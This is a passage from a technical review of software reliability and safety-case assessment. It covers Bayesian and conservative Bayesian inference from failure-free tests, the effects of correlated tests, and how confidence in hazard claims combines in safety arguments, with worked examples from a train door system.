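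Engineering standards reflect this difficulty but do not resolve it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at the highest safety level, but another part acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very hard.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. They deny ever setting a fixed limit, such as a pfd of 0.0001, though later writers often cited the 1993 papers for one. By 2011, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was whether the test equipment could be trusted rather than how many tests could be run. Requirements had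 also become stricter, and the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to have a pfd no worse than one in a billion, a hundredth of the figure for Sizewell B.

### How much the prior contributes

A flat prior is very pessimistic, although it looks neutral. If any rate up to once an hour is possible, an assessor with a flat prior initially gives H2 a one in a million chance of meeting its limit. Few engineers would put the chance that low for a door they helped to design. Statisticians also use a prior proportional to 1/√λ, which favours low rates. With this prior, 95 per cent confidence takes 1.9 million clean hours, compared with 3 million for the flat prior.

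The stronger the prior, the less testing is needed. In one family of priors that Littlewood and Strigini use, prior belief has the same effect as earlier failure-free operation. An assessor who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must start with a prior equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the total.

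The obvious source of such belief is the developer's track record. If a method has produced n systems and all n met their targets, an assessor who began with no opinion of the method should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target, which is 90 per cent after eight successes out of eight. But to count a past project as a success, we must know that its product met its target, and for a very low rate that takes the same impossibly long record. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

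### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor with some grounds for optimism may be able to defend only one statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the pfd is at most 0.0001". Assessors usually fill in the rest of the prior by picking a standard curve that fits the statement. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, object that this practice assumes plenty of failure data, which would soon outweigh the choice of curve. A safety-critical system usually has no recorded failures, so the curve's shape still affects the answer.

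Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, instead extends the worst-case bound for a single demand to account for test results. The assessor updates every prior that fits the statement and reports the worst answer, which again comes from a simple prior.

Suppose the assessor who made the statement above sees 1,000 demands without a failure and wants to know how confident to be that the pfd is at most 0.001. If the pfd is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^1000.

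1. A belief of 0.9 must lie somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. Every value in that range satisfies the bound of 0.001, so the worst choice is the value that the clean run supports least. That is 0.0001, where the chance of a clean run is 0.905.
2. The remaining 0.1 must lie above 0.0001. Belief placed between 0.0001 and 0.001 would count in favour of the bound, so in the worst case it all lies above 0.001. It does most harm at the value there that best explains a clean run, which is just above 0.001, where the chance is 0.368.
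3. Bayes' rule weighs the two. The good case gets 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and the bad case gets 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037. Confidence in the bound is 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or 95.7 per cent.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) sets out the general rule behind these steps. With a flat prior, the same 1,000 demands would give only 63 per cent confidence. The assessor who starts at 90 per cent confidence reaches 99 per cent after 2,663 failure-free demands, while the flat prior requires 4,602. Even under a worst-case interpretation, a modest prior belief therefore reduces the testing needed by over 40 per cent.

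Testing raises confidence least when the assessor's doubt is about a system that only just misses the bound, because such a system takes longer to rule out than a much worse one. If the assessor's 10 per cent doubt were instead about a system that fails once in a hundred demands, 1,000 demands without a failure would raise confidence above 99.999 per cent.

This also means that testing greatly reduces the pessimism of bounds based on prior belief alone. For the assessor in the worked case, 1,000 failure-free demands cut the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7,200. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert has 99 per cent confidence in a pfd of 0.0005, and only 50 failure-free demands reduce the worst case from 0.0105 to 0.00057.

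It never falls below 0.0005, however, because the expert has said nothing about how belief spreads below that value, and the worst prior puts all of that belief at 0.0005 itself. Likewise, the assessor in the worked case has no confidence in a bound of 0.00005, even after a million demands without a failure. Bishop and colleagues accept that a real expert would find this too pessimistic. The expert could add a second statement about lower pfds, but people are bad at judging such small probabilities.

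### Belief that the software has no faults

The floor disappears if the assessor gives some probability to a pfd of exactly zero. Fault-free software passes every test, so each failure-free demand makes it more probable relative to any faulty alternative. Bishop and colleagues prove that confidence in fault-freeness approaches 1 as failure-free demands accumulate, however small it was at the start.

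In the worked case, suppose 0.5 of the 0.9 is belief that the software has no faults. Confidence in a pfd of 0.001 after 1,000 demands then barely changes, rising from 95.7 to 95.9 per cent. The effect is much larger for the stricter bound of 0.00005, where 100,000 failure-free demands now give at least 99.5 per cent confidence instead of none.

Zhao and colleagues derive a limit for an assessor who states only a probability θ that a system cannot fail catastrophically. After n runs without such a failure, the expected chance of one on the next run is at most about 0.37 × (1 − θ)/(θn). With 90 per cent belief and 1,000 clean runs, this is roughly 1 in 24,000, while a flat prior would give 1 in 1,000. They tried the method on a simulated underwater robot that turns valves. After 49 missions without a catastrophic failure, the worst-case estimate for one dangerous situation, muddy water, was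 3.2 in 100,000. This was about three times the value built into the simulation, 1 in 100,000, so the estimate erred on the safe side.

Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable claiming a 50 or 90 per cent chance that a program is perfect than claiming a low failure rate. An engineer can argue that a program does one simple job, has a simple design and has passed formal verification, so its developers may have got it completely right. It is much harder to explain why a program that certainly contains faults should fail only once in 10 million demands. Littlewood and Strigini add that most recommended practice in software engineering aims to prevent and remove faults, so it is evidence of perfection rather than of any particular failure rate. But they also complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, and without such records a figure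 like 50 per cent remains a judgement.

This argument does not apply to some systems. Salako and Zhao accept that a simple reactor protection system could be perfect, but they rule this out for self-driving cars, which depend on imperfect machine learning to do a complicated job.

### Surviving many demands, and what a failure does

The owner of a system usually wants it to survive years of demands, not just the next one. The worst prior for one question is not the worst for another, so the chance of surviving many demands needs its own calculation. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who divides the possible pfds into any number of ranges and assigns a probability to each. They prove the lowest possible chance of surviving the next m demands after any mixture of successes and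 failures. The worst prior puts all the probability for each range at a single point, usually one end of the range. As the assessor adds more and narrower ranges, the worst-case answer approaches the one from a complete prior distribution.

Salako and Muhammad's main example shows how much the required testing can depend on the full shape of the prior. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands justify a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 46. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of pfd (up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above), the requirement rises to 46,861. Two other claims, a 90 per cent chance of surviving 500 demands and an 82 per cent chance of surviving 1,000, also need 4,602 failure-free demands under the flat prior, and their requirements rise to 49,322 and 51,882. Moving the upper boundary between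 the ranges lowers the figures to between about 39,000 and 44,000. Since the beliefs about the three ranges are the same in both cases, the roughly tenfold gap comes from the smooth shape of the flat prior. An assessor who can justify only the three probabilities has no right to assume that shape.

One failure during the test raises the total number of demands needed for the 99 per cent claim from 4,602 to 9,229 under the flat prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 under the three-range prior. If the assessor has divided the pfds into only two ranges, no amount of further testing can restore confidence in the claim. The worst prior puts the favourable belief at a pfd of zero, which the failure has disproved, and can put the rest close to 1. A failure also disproves fault-freeness, so prior belief in it no longer supports the claim. Further testing can help only if the assessor stated beforehand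 how likely the software was to be very good but imperfect.

### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that demands are independent, but real tests can be correlated. A series of demands may all come from the same easy part of the software's input range, or a fault in the test equipment may hide every failure. Difficult inputs also cluster, since an aircraft that meets turbulence will probably meet more soon.

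Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model dependence between tests with one extra parameter, the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. If this equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If it is higher, successes and failures come in clusters. In the extreme case, every result repeats the first, so a system with a pfd just above 0.001 has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing a series of tests of any length.

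They prove that if an assessor gives any probability to positive correlation and has a continuous prior for the pfd, worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. In their example, three assessors start with 60, 63 and 83 per cent confidence that a reactor protection system has a pfd of at most 0.0001, and each has 5 per cent belief in positive correlation. Their confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and declines. It stays high longest for the assessor who began most confident. Adding 5 per cent belief in negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, makes no visible difference, since a long run without failures is already strong evidence against it.

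Salako and Zhao extend the result to an assessor who can make only a single statement about the pfd. Their rule, applied to the worked case with just 1 per cent belief in positive correlation, gives these values for confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001:

| Failure-free demands | Tests certainly independent | 1% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
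| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | over 99.99% | 37.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

This counterintuitive decline occurs because a test rig that cannot detect failures could also explain the record. In the worst prior, a good system has a pfd of exactly 0.0001 and should fail about ten times in 100,000 demands. Such a system would be very unlikely to complete that many demands without failure, so a clean record points towards a faulty rig. The result is partly due to the method's pessimism, because a real assessor would also consider that the pfd might be far below 0.0001.

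Belief that the system has no faults prevents the collapse in confidence, because a fault-free system would produce a clean record of any length. Confidence still has a ceiling, however. In Salako and Zhao's reactor example, the assessor starts with 70 per cent belief that the software has no faults. If the assessor also has 5 per cent belief in positive correlation, confidence in the bound can rise to at most about 93 per cent, because more clean tests cannot distinguish a fault-free system from a faulty one whose tests are perfectly misleading.

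For software that cannot be perfect, Salako and Zhao report that 100,000 failure-free tests support an upper bound of 0.000047 on the pfd with 99 per cent confidence if the tests are independent. A prior belief of only 0.35 per cent that the tests are positively correlated weakens this bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times worse.

A few failures can lead to more confidence than none. Salako and Zhao consider a fleet of self-driving cars that must have no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. If the fleet has no fatal events, doubt about independence eventually lowers confidence. If it has a few isolated ones and then drives for long enough without another, confidence can approach certainty, because a mixture of failures and successes cannot come from a process in which every result repeats the first. But the fleet must drive much further,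 and if belief in positive correlation was at least as strong as belief that the cars met their design goal, confidence stays at zero however far it drives.

When software has a long record without failures, an assessor should try to rule out the unwelcome explanations for that record before running more tests. For example, engineers could plant known faults in a copy of the software and see whether the test equipment catches them.

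### What the record has to be like

Besides independence, the calculations assume realistic conditions, an unchanged system and reliable detection of failures. Any of these assumptions can be false without it showing in the count of failure-free hours.

Tests must present each kind of demand as often as real use does. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that no method existed for converting a result from one environment to another. Suppose H2 happens only in freezing weather, which makes up 10 per cent of service hours but 1 per cent of test hours. The rate in service is then ten times the rate on test, so 3 million test hours without H2 give 95 per cent confidence that the service rate is below ten per million hours, rather than one.

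The system must also stay the same. Any repair or update may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the system. If engineers restart the count with every release, a fleet of a thousand doors that receives new software every 90 days never collects more than about 2.2 million hours on one version, enough for 88 per cent confidence in the limit for H2. To carry hours over from an older version, they need a separate argument that the changes could not have affected the hazard.

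Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing. Many people would instead restart the test after the repair and ignore what came before. Suppose a test requires 4,602 demands in a row without a failure, and the system fails on demand 100. Restarting would end the test at demand 4,702, while the more cautious rule would extend it to demand 9,229.

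Finally, someone has to notice when the hazard occurs. People will probably notice a door that opens at speed, but they may miss one that unlocks for a second and locks again. If the monitoring equipment misses half of all occurrences at random, 3 million hours without a recorded occurrence give 95 per cent confidence in a limit of two per million hours, and the company needs 6 million such hours to support the original limit. If the equipment always misses one kind of occurrence, the company can't use its records to estimate how common that kind is, however many hours they cover.

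## How do beliefs about hazard bounds and mitigations combine into belief that a system is safe?

A long clean record might give an assessor 95 per cent confidence that H2 occurs less than once in a million hours. Before approving the train, the assessor also needs a view on H1, on whether the hazard list is complete, and on whether these claims together establish that the train is acceptably safe. Nešić and colleagues offer a way to combine these beliefs into a single degree of confidence in the conclusion. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication, but it is harder to say what each number is a probability of and when an assessor may multiply them.

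In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) advise assessors against judging a whole argument at once. They cite psychological research showing that people handle complex inferences from uncertain sources badly, so they ask reviewers to judge only the basic elements and use a fixed procedure to combine those judgments. Nešić and colleagues took the example with H1 and H2 from this paper and divide the work in much the same way, but they use ordinary probability, whereas Ayoub and colleagues use Dempster–Shafer theory.

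### What the number measures

The definition of belief uses model theory, the branch of logic that defines when a statement is true of a given situation. A claim is true if a complete description of the real system, its environment and its engineering records would satisfy it.

For some claims, engineers can assemble enough of this description to check. They can check whether every hazard on a list has a matching safety goal by using the hazard log, the specification and the records that link the two. To check whether software always meets a requirement, they would need every state the software can reach, which is usually an enormous number. For claims about operation on a real railway, they would also need to know everything the environment might do. The description is therefore only partly known.

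Evidence and context narrow it down. Evidence consists of claims that somebody has established by examining the system, such as "the software passed the test suite for H2". Context consists of statements that the author takes as fixed, such as the limit for H2 or the fact that the identified hazards are H1 and H2. Belief in a claim q is the probability that the real system satisfies q, given that it satisfies the context C and the evidence E:

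belief in q = P(q | C, E)

Nešić and colleagues use a formal language as a stand-in for English to define their terms exactly. The calculation requires only the probabilities, so nobody has to write out the complete description or translate a safety case into logic.

Under this definition, evidence is a report of what somebody found, and it is treated as true regardless of what it implies. "The software passed the test suite" is true even if the test suite was poor, and "the software failed the test suite" would also be evidence. Any doubt about what a pass shows has to be represented elsewhere in the calculation.

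### One rule for two kinds of claim

The mitigation claim about H1 and the hazard bound on H2 can enter the same calculation because the example's inference rule covers both. Under this rule, a hazard is sufficiently mitigated if the designers have eliminated it or it occurs less often than its limit. H1 meets the first condition and H2 meets the second, so both are "sufficiently mitigated". The context supplies the limit needed to apply the rule to H2. It also states that H1 and H2 are the only identified hazards, so standard rules of logic can combine the two results into "all identified hazards are sufficiently mitigated".

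An argument can use a rule only if its premises have the form the rule requires. Nešić and colleagues call this syntactic matching. If a test report correctly shows that H2 occurs more often than its limit allows, the report contradicts the premise the rule requires, so the argument no longer matches the rule. They treat missing evidence the same way.

### Deriving the lower limit

Let p₁ be the claim that H1 has been eliminated and p₂ the claim that H2 occurs less often than its limit. Let r be the inference rule and q the conclusion that all identified hazards are sufficiently mitigated. The derivation has four steps.

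1. Each of p₁, p₂ and r can be true or false, which makes eight cases. By the law of total probability, P(q | C, E) is the sum, over the eight cases, of the probability that the case holds and q is true.

2. Keep only the case in which p₁, p₂ and r are all true. The other seven terms cannot be negative, so leaving them out can only lower the total:

   P(q | C, E) ≥ P(q, r, p₁, p₂ | C, E)

3. Break the remaining term into a chain of conditional probabilities. This step is exact:

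   P(q | r, p₁, p₂, C, E) × P(r | p₁, p₂, C, E) × P(p₁ | p₂, C, E) × P(p₂ | C, E)

4. Simplify the factors by assuming independence. Once the premises are given, the evidence behind them has no further bearing on whether q follows. Whether the rule is valid depends on the context, not on these particular premises or their evidence. And given the evidence, learning that one premise is true does not change belief in the other.

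The result is

P(q | C, E) ≥ P(q | r, p₁, p₂, C) × P(r | C) × P(p₁ | C, E) × P(p₂ | C, E)

Belief in the conclusion is at least the product of the belief that the argument matches the rule, the belief in the rule, and the belief in each premise. A good match gets a value of 1, and counter-evidence or missing evidence gets a value near 0. Each additional premise adds a factor to the product. In a full safety case, the analyst works up from the evidence, using each conclusion as a premise in the argument above it.

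If the match and the rule both have a value of 1, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident about H1 and 95 per cent confident about H2, the lower limit is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent.

### What the seven omitted cases contain

Nešić and colleagues leave out the other cases partly because they expect those cases to contribute little. They also want to avoid a weakness of earlier Bayesian networks, which required assessors to estimate the probability that a conclusion is true when one of its premises is false. Assessors can rarely do this, and if they guess too high, the system can look safe even after a crucial premise has failed.

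A premise can be enough to establish a conclusion without being necessary for it, so they go too far in adding that a premise is irrelevant if the conclusion can survive without it. Their own rule is an example. If the designers have not quite eliminated H1, it may still occur less often than its limit, and so be sufficiently mitigated. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that H1 is gone and thinks that, if it is not, there is an even chance that it is below its limit. Belief that H1 is sufficiently mitigated should then be 95 per cent, but an argument whose only premise is elimination gives a lower bound of 90 per cent.

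The inequality still holds in such cases, but the limit can be far below the belief that the evidence justifies. The gap is largest where a system has real redundancy. If either of two interlocks is enough to keep the doors shut, an argument with the premises "interlock A works" and "interlock B works" gives a smaller limit than an argument that mentions only A. An author can avoid this by writing a single premise, "at least one interlock works", and supporting it separately.

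If the lower limit on the probability that the system is safe is 85.5 per cent, the probability that it is unsafe is therefore at most 14.5 per cent. It may be less, because the system may be safe for reasons not included in the argument.

### A fault in the treatment of the rule

One of the independence assumptions can turn the supposed lower limit into an overestimate. Nešić and colleagues write the inference rule as the logical formula "if the premises, then the conclusion". In standard logic, such a formula is true whenever a premise is false, so doubt about the premises makes the formula *more* probable.

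Suppose an assessor has 50 per cent confidence in the only premise of an argument. If the premise is true, the conclusion is 60 per cent likely to be true, and if the premise is false, the conclusion is false. Belief in the conclusion should therefore be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. The formula "if the premise is true, then the conclusion is true" fails only when the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, so belief in the formula is 80 per cent. Multiplying belief in the premise by belief in the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, which is too high.

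The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that a rule is either valid in every situation or follows from the context, so the premises make no difference to it. This is correct for provable rules, but a rule such as "software that passes these tests meets its requirement" is at best usually right.

To fix this, the assessor should estimate belief in a rule as the probability of the conclusion *given that all the premises are true*, which is the unsimplified factor in step 3. This probability hardly differs from belief in the formula when the premises are nearly certain. For example, if confidence in the premise is 99 per cent and the conclusion has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the premise, belief in the formula is 90.1 per cent instead of 90.

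### The argument as a Bayesian network

A real safety case contains hundreds of claims, and several arguments may rely on the same one. Nešić and colleagues therefore encode the inequality as a Bayesian network, which ordinary software can evaluate. Each claim, item of evidence and piece of context becomes a node that is either satisfied or not, and each rule becomes a node that is either sound or not. Each conclusion receives arrows from its premises, its rule and any context it depends on. The analyst then sets all evidence and context nodes to satisfied.

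Standard GSN diagrams leave out some of what the network needs, so the method adds constraints. Claims must support another claim through a strategy, which states the inference rule. Every strategy needs a justification. GSN does not allow a strategy between a claim and its evidence, but that step also relies on an inference rule, such as "if software passes tests of this kind, the hazard is below its limit". The method adds a node for each of these implicit rules when it builds the network.

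Every node has a table of probabilities, and the values are of three kinds.

- **Values for conclusions.** If the argument matches its rule, the conclusion has probability 1 when all the premises are satisfied and the rule is sound. For every other combination it has probability 0. These zeros remove the omitted cases from the calculation, so that the network computes the lower limit and not an estimate of the belief itself.

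- **Values for stated rules.** An analyst normally has to choose these by judgement. Nešić and colleagues allow a value of 1 if someone has proved that the rule follows from the context, or if a standard prescribes the rule and the safety case sets out to show compliance with that standard.

- **Values for the implicit rules between evidence and claims.** These also need judgement, but the paper suggests drawing on experiments that measure how well testing, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and code review find faults.

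Values of the last kind must be converted when they come from the literature, because these experiments typically report the share of faults that a method finds, whereas the network requires as input the probability that a claim is true after the method has found nothing. In the earlier example from Delic and colleagues, the test caught 87 per cent of bugs, but a clean result left 99.6 per cent confidence that a module did not have the bug, because only 3 per cent of modules had it to begin with. If 60 per cent had it, the same result would leave 84 per cent confidence. Copying 0.87 into the network would therefore understate confidence in the first case and overstate it in the second.

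Nešić and colleagues expect software to generate the network from the diagram. This would suit the setting of *Automated creation of safety cases for highly configurable systems*, a KTH dissertation that also presents a method of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that automatic translation can capture the important dependencies between claims, because a safety argument normally does not record them. A network with the same shape as the argument leaves them out too. They think someone has to work out these dependencies and draw them.

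### Doubts about tools and staff

Several earlier methods combined every doubt about a test report, such as a faulty tool or a misread result, into one number for belief in the evidence.

The method of Nešić and colleagues instead requires the person writing the safety case to turn each source of doubt into a claim with its own support, such as "the test tool is properly qualified" or "the reviewers are competent". The claim becomes an extra premise wherever the evidence is used. In the diagram, a context shape refers to this claim elsewhere in the safety case, and every claim that rests directly on evidence must have at least one such shape. This often adds little work, because ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, and IEC 61508 already require developers to justify their tools and test coverage. Nešić and colleagues also believe that the method makes confirmation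 bias less likely, because a written doubt is harder to ignore.

Bloomfield and Rushby use sideclaims for the same purpose. In one of their examples, engineers measure how much of a program their tests exercise and infer that it contains no unreachable code. The sideclaim could require them to measure coverage on the code the machine runs, not the source code. With 80 per cent confidence in the coverage claim, 90 per cent in the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95 for the inference, confidence that there is no unreachable code is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4 per cent. This has the same form as the product of premises and rule in the other model.

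Another option is to keep these doubts out of the main argument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) attaches a separate confidence model, also a Bayesian network, to the links between claims and evidence. This keeps the main argument shorter, but readers have to look in two places to see why a claim deserves belief.

With either arrangement, an assessor must avoid counting the same doubt twice. If the 95 per cent for H2 already allows for faulty monitoring equipment, adding a claim that the equipment works would lower the result again for the same reason.

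### A worked case

Nešić and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on a slightly larger fragment, which concludes that a system is acceptably safe. It has two branches, one arguing that the developers have identified all significant hazards and the other that they have mitigated H1 and H2. The values are:

| Part of the argument | Belief |
|---|---|
| The review shows that hazard identification is complete | 0.9 |
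| The tests show that H2 is below its limit | 0.95 |
| The formal verification shows that H1 has been eliminated | 0.99 |
| Each of three tools is properly qualified | 0.99 each |
| The staff are competent | 0.99 |
| The two stated inference rules are sound | 1 each |

(The paper lists the values in an order that suggests tests for H1 and formal verification for H2. The product is the same.)

The stated rules have a value of 1 because they follow logically from the definitions in the context, which the authors adapted from ISO 26262. The lower limit for the top claim is therefore

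0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.81

None of these values comes from data about a real system. The values 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 were chosen to reflect increasingly rigorous methods and to bring the total close to the 0.8 or so that earlier methods gave for the same fragment. The similar totals were meant to give a common starting point for comparing how the methods respond to changes in the argument. In those comparisons, the new model's total mostly moved in the expected direction.

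The product form shows where more work would help. Raising belief in the review from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the total from 0.81 to 0.86, while raising belief in the formal verification to 1 lifts it only to 0.82. Software for Bayesian networks can rank every node this way, which helps in large safety cases where the weakest part is hard to spot.

The paper sets no threshold for deciding whether 0.81 is enough. It suggests that a company could set one by starting from the result for a system already known to be safe and adjusting it. The threshold would also need to depend on the size of the argument, because every extra source of doubt lowers the product. With 69 parts at 0.99 each, the lower limit falls below 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplying confidence in this way but now reserve it for special cases, largely because the results shrink with every level of the argument and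 hardly reflect how its parts fit together.

### When the product is a guaranteed lower limit

The model assumes that the premises are conditionally independent. Under this assumption, an assessor who has read all the proofs and test reports and then learns for certain that H1 is gone has no reason to change their belief about H2. Nešić and colleagues support the assumption by pointing out that safety arguments published over 20 years mostly treat premises as independent, and that the notations forbid dependencies or never use them. But this is evidence of how people draw arguments, and the claims in them could still be dependent.

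The lower limit holds under a weaker condition than independence. Step 3 contains the factor P(p₁ | p₂, C, E), and step 4 replaces it with P(p₁ | C, E). The product remains a lower limit as long as the replacement is no larger than the original, which means that learning one premise is true does not reduce belief in the other. With more than two premises, the same condition must hold for each premise as the assessor learns the others one by one.

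Shared sources of error usually satisfy this condition. When both claims rest on the same requirements document, finding that either is true suggests the document is sound, which raises belief in the other. The probability that both are true is then higher than the product of their separate probabilities, so the product is a conservative estimate.

Negative dependence is the dangerous case because multiplying the confidence in two claims then overstates the chance that both are true. It can arise when a measure against one hazard makes another worse. Suppose a stronger door lock prevents doors from opening at speed but may trap passengers in a fire. An assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the lock is too weak and a 10 per cent chance that it is too strong. Each hazard claim has 90 per cent confidence, and the product is 81 per cent. But because the lock cannot be both too weak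 and too strong, the chance that both claims are true is 80 per cent.

Safety engineers look for such conflicts. *All hazards are tolerable and ALARP holistically* is part of a safety argument for a machine with propellers (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). It compares the strategies for two hazards and finds that neither interferes with the other and that both reach their final safe state by cutting power to the propellers. It also identifies a single point of failure, the symbolic AI that sets priorities between the hazards, and argues that the combined risk is still tolerable. A check like this gives an assessor grounds that multiplication alone cannot provide for ruling out one obvious source of negative dependence.

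When doubts are small, dependence between the parts of a case can reduce belief in the top claim only slightly below the product. The chance that at least one part of the worked case fails cannot exceed the sum of the individual doubts, regardless of how the parts depend on one another. That sum is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 4 × 0.01, or 0.2, so belief in the top claim is at least 0.80, compared with 0.81 from the product. The difference grows with the doubts. Three premises with 60 per cent confidence each have a product of 21.6 per cent, but with the worst possible dependence, the probability that all three are true is zero.

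With positive dependence, the lower limit still holds, but it can hide how fragile the argument is. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, began with a real incident in which engineers discovered, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, across many branches of the argument. They then wrote an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence, and recorded who had produced and approved each item. A program flagged that one approver had accepted a 29-page report in less than three hours. The same person had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting those approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68 per cent.

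The percentage depends on invented starting values, but the structural problem is real. A network with a separate node for each approval would treat these as separate small doubts. The encoding of Nešić and colleagues can represent this correctly if the author writes a single claim about the approver's competence and reuses it wherever it applies. The network then counts the doubt once, and lowering belief in that node shows how much the result depends on it. In the worked case, merging the three claims about tools into one would raise the result from 0.81 to 0.83, even though the argument would then depend on a single tool. An author therefore has to check both the result and its sensitivity to individual claims.

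### Rules that come from a standard

A rule from a standard can receive a value of 1 in a safety case that argues compliance with that standard. The paper's example is from ISO 26262, which defines a correctly specified safety requirement as one that is unambiguous, comprehensible, atomic (it states only one thing) and so on. A requirement with these properties is therefore correctly specified as the standard uses the term.

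This cannot be wrong as a definition, but an unambiguous, comprehensible and atomic requirement can still specify the wrong thing, such as a braking distance that is too long for wet rails. A value of 1 is right if the top claim is "the system complies with the standard". If the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe in the ordinary sense, using a value of 1 means assuming that any system that meets the standard's definitions is safe.

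This exemption could make a large difference if authors used it freely. Standards also recommend kinds of evidence, and the paper says the implicit rules between evidence and claims correspond exactly to these recommendations. The worked case still gives those rules values below 1. Setting them to 1 because the standard recommends reviews, tests and formal verification would leave only the doubts about tools and staff, and would raise the lower limit from 0.81 to 0.96 without any new evidence.

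An assessor who is judging safety and not only compliance can add a premise that the standard is adequate for this system. With 95 per cent confidence in that premise, the result for the worked case falls to 0.77. The confidence figure would be hard to justify, but leaving the premise out amounts to treating it as certain.

Context raises a similar problem because the network treats every assumption as certainly true, so moving a doubtful statement from the claims to the assumptions removes the doubt from the calculation. In the worked case, the completeness of hazard identification is a claim and contributes a factor of 0.9. Making it an assumption instead, as in the GSN standard's own example, would remove that factor and raise the lower limit from 0.81 to at least 0.90. Both numbers are correct as beliefs given their stated contexts, but the contexts differ, so readers should compare the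 assumptions before comparing the results.

### A false bound has no size

The node for H2 has only two states: either the hazard occurs less often than once in a million hours or it does not. The network does not represent by how much the system misses the limit.

Suppose an assessor is 94 per cent confident in the bound for H2. In one design, a mechanical lock guarantees that the rate cannot exceed 2 per million hours even if the bound is false. In another, nothing prevents the rate from reaching once in a hundred hours, which is 10,000 per million. The capped formula from earlier gives expected rates of up to

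0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 = 1.06 per million hours

for the design with the lock, and

0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 10,000 ≈ 601 per million hours

for the design without it. The network would return the same belief in the top claim for both. It would also treat a 6 per cent doubt about a jammed toilet door and a 6 per cent doubt about a door that opens at speed as equally damaging, although an accident with one is far worse than with the other.

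Nešić and colleagues set out to calculate belief in a claim, not expected harm, so this limits how the result can be used but is not an error in the derivation. Nodes in a Bayesian network can have more than two states, so an analyst could give the H2 node several frequency ranges, each with its own probability. The inference rule would then also need to change, because "sufficiently mitigated" depends only on whether the rate exceeds the limit, not on how far. It is simpler to leave the network as it is and calculate the expected rate of each serious hazard separately with the capped formula.

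## What changes when the supporting claims depend on one another?

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences as a general rule. In December 2025 they also dropped the rule they had recommended for correlated claims, adding up the doubts, because it too can only lower confidence from one level of the argument to the next.

They trace the problem to the different reasons for putting several claims under one conclusion. Two claims might cover different operating conditions, or they might be two ways of establishing the same thing. A check of the logic treats these cases alike, because it requires every claim to be true. A calculation of confidence should not, since a second way of establishing something ought to raise confidence in it. Their new method therefore starts only after an assessor has judged the argument logically sound, and it offers a choice of formulas.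 They apply each one to a conclusion that rests on three claims, with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | All claims needed, any dependence |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | All claims needed, independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All claims needed, each later figure assumes the earlier claims are true |
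| Simple average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8)/3 | 0.85 | Separate circumstances, equal weights |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | Separate circumstances, unequal weights |
| Maximum | largest of the three | 0.9 | Any one claim enough, support nested |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | Any one claim enough, doubts independent |

(Bloomfield and Rushby print the last two confidences of the weighted average in the opposite order, which would give 0.86.)

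Doubt about the conclusion ranges from 0.3 to 45 per cent, depending on the formula. Most changes to the three inputs would affect the result less than the choice of formula does.

### The chance that every claim is true

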